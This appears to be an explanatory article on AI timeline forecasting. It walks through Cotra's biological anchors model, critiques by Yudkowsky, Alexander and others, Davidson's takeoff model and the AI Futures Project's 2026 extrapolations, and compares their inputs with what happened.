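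Cotra estimated the training compute for most of her scenarios as

F × H × KP^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. She set F at about 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she thought artificial designs were somewhat less efficient. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. KP^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs. She took K and α from experiments and theory.

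H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before the training process can tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait for years. If a model needs roughly one example per parameter and the horizon is 30 seconds, training takes

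10^16 × 30 × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^32 FLOP.

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six "anchors" and weighted each one. The medians and weights in the table come from a summary by Epoch AI, and the last column is a simplified calculation.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median, FLOP | Weight | Affordable around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 |
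| Short horizon | brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 2039 |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2047 |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% | 2057 |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2070s |

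The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The anchors combine biological estimates with Cotra's own assumptions. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 in 32 years, but Cotra set the lifetime anchor ten thousand times higher. She reasoned that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that AI developers were already close to the lower figure without having produced anything transformative. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm.

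### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the model projects how much computation developers can afford. Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. In the model, spending on the largest run then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output. The model also assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years and that better methods halve the amount required every two to three years.

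With two and a half years for methods, the gap closes by

1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year,

or a factor of about 2.5. The short-horizon anchor needs 250,000 times as much compute as the 2025 run, which is 17.9 doublings. Dividing by 1.3 gives just under 14 years, so a developer could afford the training around 2039. The later dates in the table follow in the same way, except that growth slows when spending reaches its ceiling around 2042.

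The forecast date depends most on the horizon length, because nobody knew it to within a factor of a billion. Switching from the short-horizon to the long-horizon anchor delays the date by 18 years. If methods had halved the computing requirement every year, the short-horizon date would move only from 2039 to 2034. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Her full model used a wide range of values for each anchor and gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which she rounded to 2050. Its probability of arrival was about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She suspected that the 2030 figure was too high, because regulation or other obstacles could get in the way, and that the 2100 figure was too low, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then.

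In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because she now thought AI could be transformative just by automating AI research, which might not require training on tasks where feedback takes a long time.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in a December 2021 essay written as a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people.) He argued that engineers will take a different route from the one by which evolution produced the brain, so the computing power evolution's route required doesn't constrain how much they will need. They might need far less than any anchor implies, once someone has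 an idea that nobody has had yet. More money would not have given the engineers of 1850 an aeroplane, because they lacked the knowledge to build one.

He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, as Cotra estimated, researchers would have three decades to find better ones and would probably do so. The date should therefore be earlier whether or not her estimate for existing methods was right.

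In a 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander considered the reply that new ideas that make AI possible with less computation are algorithmic progress, which Cotra had already included. To show the weakness of this reply, he imagined a Victorian scientist who says that people could already reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so a rocket is merely a more efficient ship. Almost any invention counts as a gain in efficiency if the comparison is absurd enough, but past gains in efficiency then don't help predict when the invention will arrive.

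The model is easier to defend as a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive. Training one gigantic network is an unusually crude way to build AI, so if that becomes affordable in a certain year, smarter methods should work by then. Read this way, the model is useful even if Yudkowsky is right about biology, but 2052 was not a neutral best guess.

Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasts in general follow "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that people always predict strong AI about 30 years ahead. *Bio Anchors* gives Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of 2023 as an example, although Vinge may have been joking. Cotra's 2052 also fits. Moravec's record doesn't, since his expected date stayed near 2030 for about two decades, while the law would have pushed it later. The law also can't explain why many forecasts now put strong AI only a few years away.

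So far, events have supported Cotra's method and Yudkowsky's conclusion. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that no new paradigm has replaced neural networks and that progress has remained fairly smooth and measurable. But he thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, as Yudkowsky had expected. It is a matter of judgment whether the reasoning models of 2024 count as the kind of new idea Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander thinks they don't.

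### How Cotra's inputs compare with events

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Growth in spending on the largest run | 1.4 times a year after 2025 | 3.5 times a year since 2020 |
| Growth in computation per dollar | 1.3 times a year | 1.4 to 1.5 times a year |
| Gain from better methods | about 1.3 times a year | about 3 times a year |

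Cotra's forecast for 2025 was quite accurate. GPT-3, the leading model when she wrote, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and she predicted growth of more than a thousandfold in five years. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

The forecast growth rates were much too low. Alexander calls Cotra's spending forecast close. That is fair for the level in 2025 but generous for the trend, because Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly to a billion dollars and then slow down, and the slowdown hasn't happened yet. She also ignored the increasing length of training runs, which contributed to the rise in spending.

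The largest error was in how fast methods would improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something nobody has built. Methods for language models have actually improved threefold a year, which halves the computation needed every seven or eight months. Alexander attributes the difference to methods improving faster on difficult tasks, where many possible gains remain, than on an easy one like recognising photographs. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

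*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Alexander reports that it has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, based on John Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's data. He writes that Cotra had expected a factor of 3.6, but this seems to be a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth of training compute alone, and multiplying her assumed growth rates gives about 2.5.

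In the simplified calculation, correcting only the rate of improvement in methods moves the medium-horizon date from 2047 to about 2035. Using 10.7 for the total moves it to about 2033, but this assumes that spending keeps growing at a pace that will be hard to sustain after 2028. The error about methods accounts for most of the shift.

The anchors themselves are harder to judge. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, training Grok 4 was equivalent to using about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, the measure Cotra used. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet nothing comparable to the Industrial Revolution has happened. It is still nearly a thousand times below the short-horizon anchor, but models have since surpassed the best people at programming contests and difficult mathematics. These abilities needed less computation than a reader of the table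 might have guessed. Cotra did expect that models trained with short horizons could write code, handle customer calls, and speed up or automate more than 5 percent of paid work.

METR's time horizons measure how long a task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long training takes to produce useful feedback. Alexander argues that METR's horizons, now many hours long, rule out an anchor with a horizon of seconds. But a model can learn mostly from predicting the next word and still complete long tasks, as current models do. If anything, this suggests that long training horizons are less necessary than Cotra feared.

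### Other critics of the inputs

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, objected that the whole complicated model depended on Moore's law continuing, since with enough doublings any anchor becomes affordable. He also objected that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image recognition. The model went wrong in that forecast, not in its assumption about Moore's law.

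Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought Cotra was too confident because she had used single values for the rates of progress. If she had allowed methods to improve by anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times a year, her model would have assigned a probability much higher than 8 percent to the years before 2030.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters in a tournament on existential risks and found substantial differences on hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

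### Davidson and the automation of research

Unlike Cotra's model, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra also worked, accounts for AI's contribution to its own progress. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the latter would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as the former.

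Growth of that size takes ten years at 2.5 times a year. Davidson's median estimate is three years, because each improvement in AI helps bring about the next. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe these feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which brings in more revenue and therefore more investment. It also speeds up chip design, which makes computing power cheaper, and can help researchers find better training methods.

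According to Alexander, the extension moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox's 2025 update moved it to around 2030. His version of the model had previously given 2040, and faster growth in compute and methods alone would have moved that to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox based the lower figure on his judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, rather than on the biological anchors. This alone would have moved the date from 2040 to 2032, further than the faster growth did.

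Davidson's feedback loops have barely begun to operate, so there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm or refute them. They will be weaker if people still have to do some essential research tasks, which would limit how fast research goes, or if progress depends more on large experiments than on labour.

### Extrapolating measured performance

In 2020 no AI could do enough useful work for anyone to measure its progress towards automating a job. Forecasters now have several years of such measurements, and can extrapolate from them without estimating how many FLOP a brain or a genome is equivalent to. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

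In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent time horizon an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one.

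A rough calculation shows how this method works. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon was about 3 hours in March 2026, and a working year has about 2,000 hours. Reaching that length takes 9.3 doublings, or a little over three years at four months each, which gives spring 2029. Kokotajlo's median is earlier because he expects the doublings to speed up. Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one would add only about six months, so the forecast date depends more on the assumed pace of doubling than on the horizon required.

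Forecasters disagree most about the shape of the trend in AI capability. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A straight-line forecast made in 2023 would have underestimated progress, and a forecast that extends the faster trend now could overestimate it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called its reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, since it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now prefers to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift an automated coder would provide and T the doubling time of u − 1, the remaining time is

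T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo guesses that the uplift is 2 today and would be 20 for an automated coder, and that its excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, his lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

The doubling time rests on weaker evidence. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But these figures may not be comparable, because the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is an average from a later survey. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

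The project's remaining method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods give similar dates. Their agreement gives Kokotajlo some confidence, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

Computing power still plays a part in these forecasts, though a smaller one. The AI Futures model converts each milestone into a level of effective compute, then projects when developers will reach it. A slowdown in building data centres therefore makes the forecast date later, and AI that speeds up research makes it earlier. The evidence for the required level now comes from the performance of existing systems. The project itself questions whether a single number for training compute can still determine how capable a model is.

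### Current forecasts compared

In its August update, the project moved its dates only slightly earlier and clarified that they assume the fastest technically feasible progress, with no deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel of experts in April and May 2026, who gave much later dates, but for a different milestone.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition |
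|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | automated coder | median mid-2028 | not clearly stated at the time |
| Lifland, April 2026 | automated coder | median mid-2030 | not clearly stated at the time |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
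| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an automated coder has to replace people in only one. The experts gave a median probability of 80 percent that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent, and their unconditional median date is after 2050.

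Definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the institute's definition of AGI. Halstead thinks such AI is quite unlikely to arrive more than five years after the automated coder, if AI also speeds up hardware design. His forecasts therefore imply AGI by the mid-2030s, about fifteen years before the experts' median. The main disagreement seems to be about Davidson's question of how quickly automating programming would lead to automating everything else.

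Both groups have a short record, and they have erred in opposite directions. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. In August 2026 they judged that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, although they had predicted it would, and AI was a less prominent public concern than they had expected. Lifland notes that the model behind the scenario had put a milestone similar to the automated coder in December 2028. He trusted the model only partly and chose 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.
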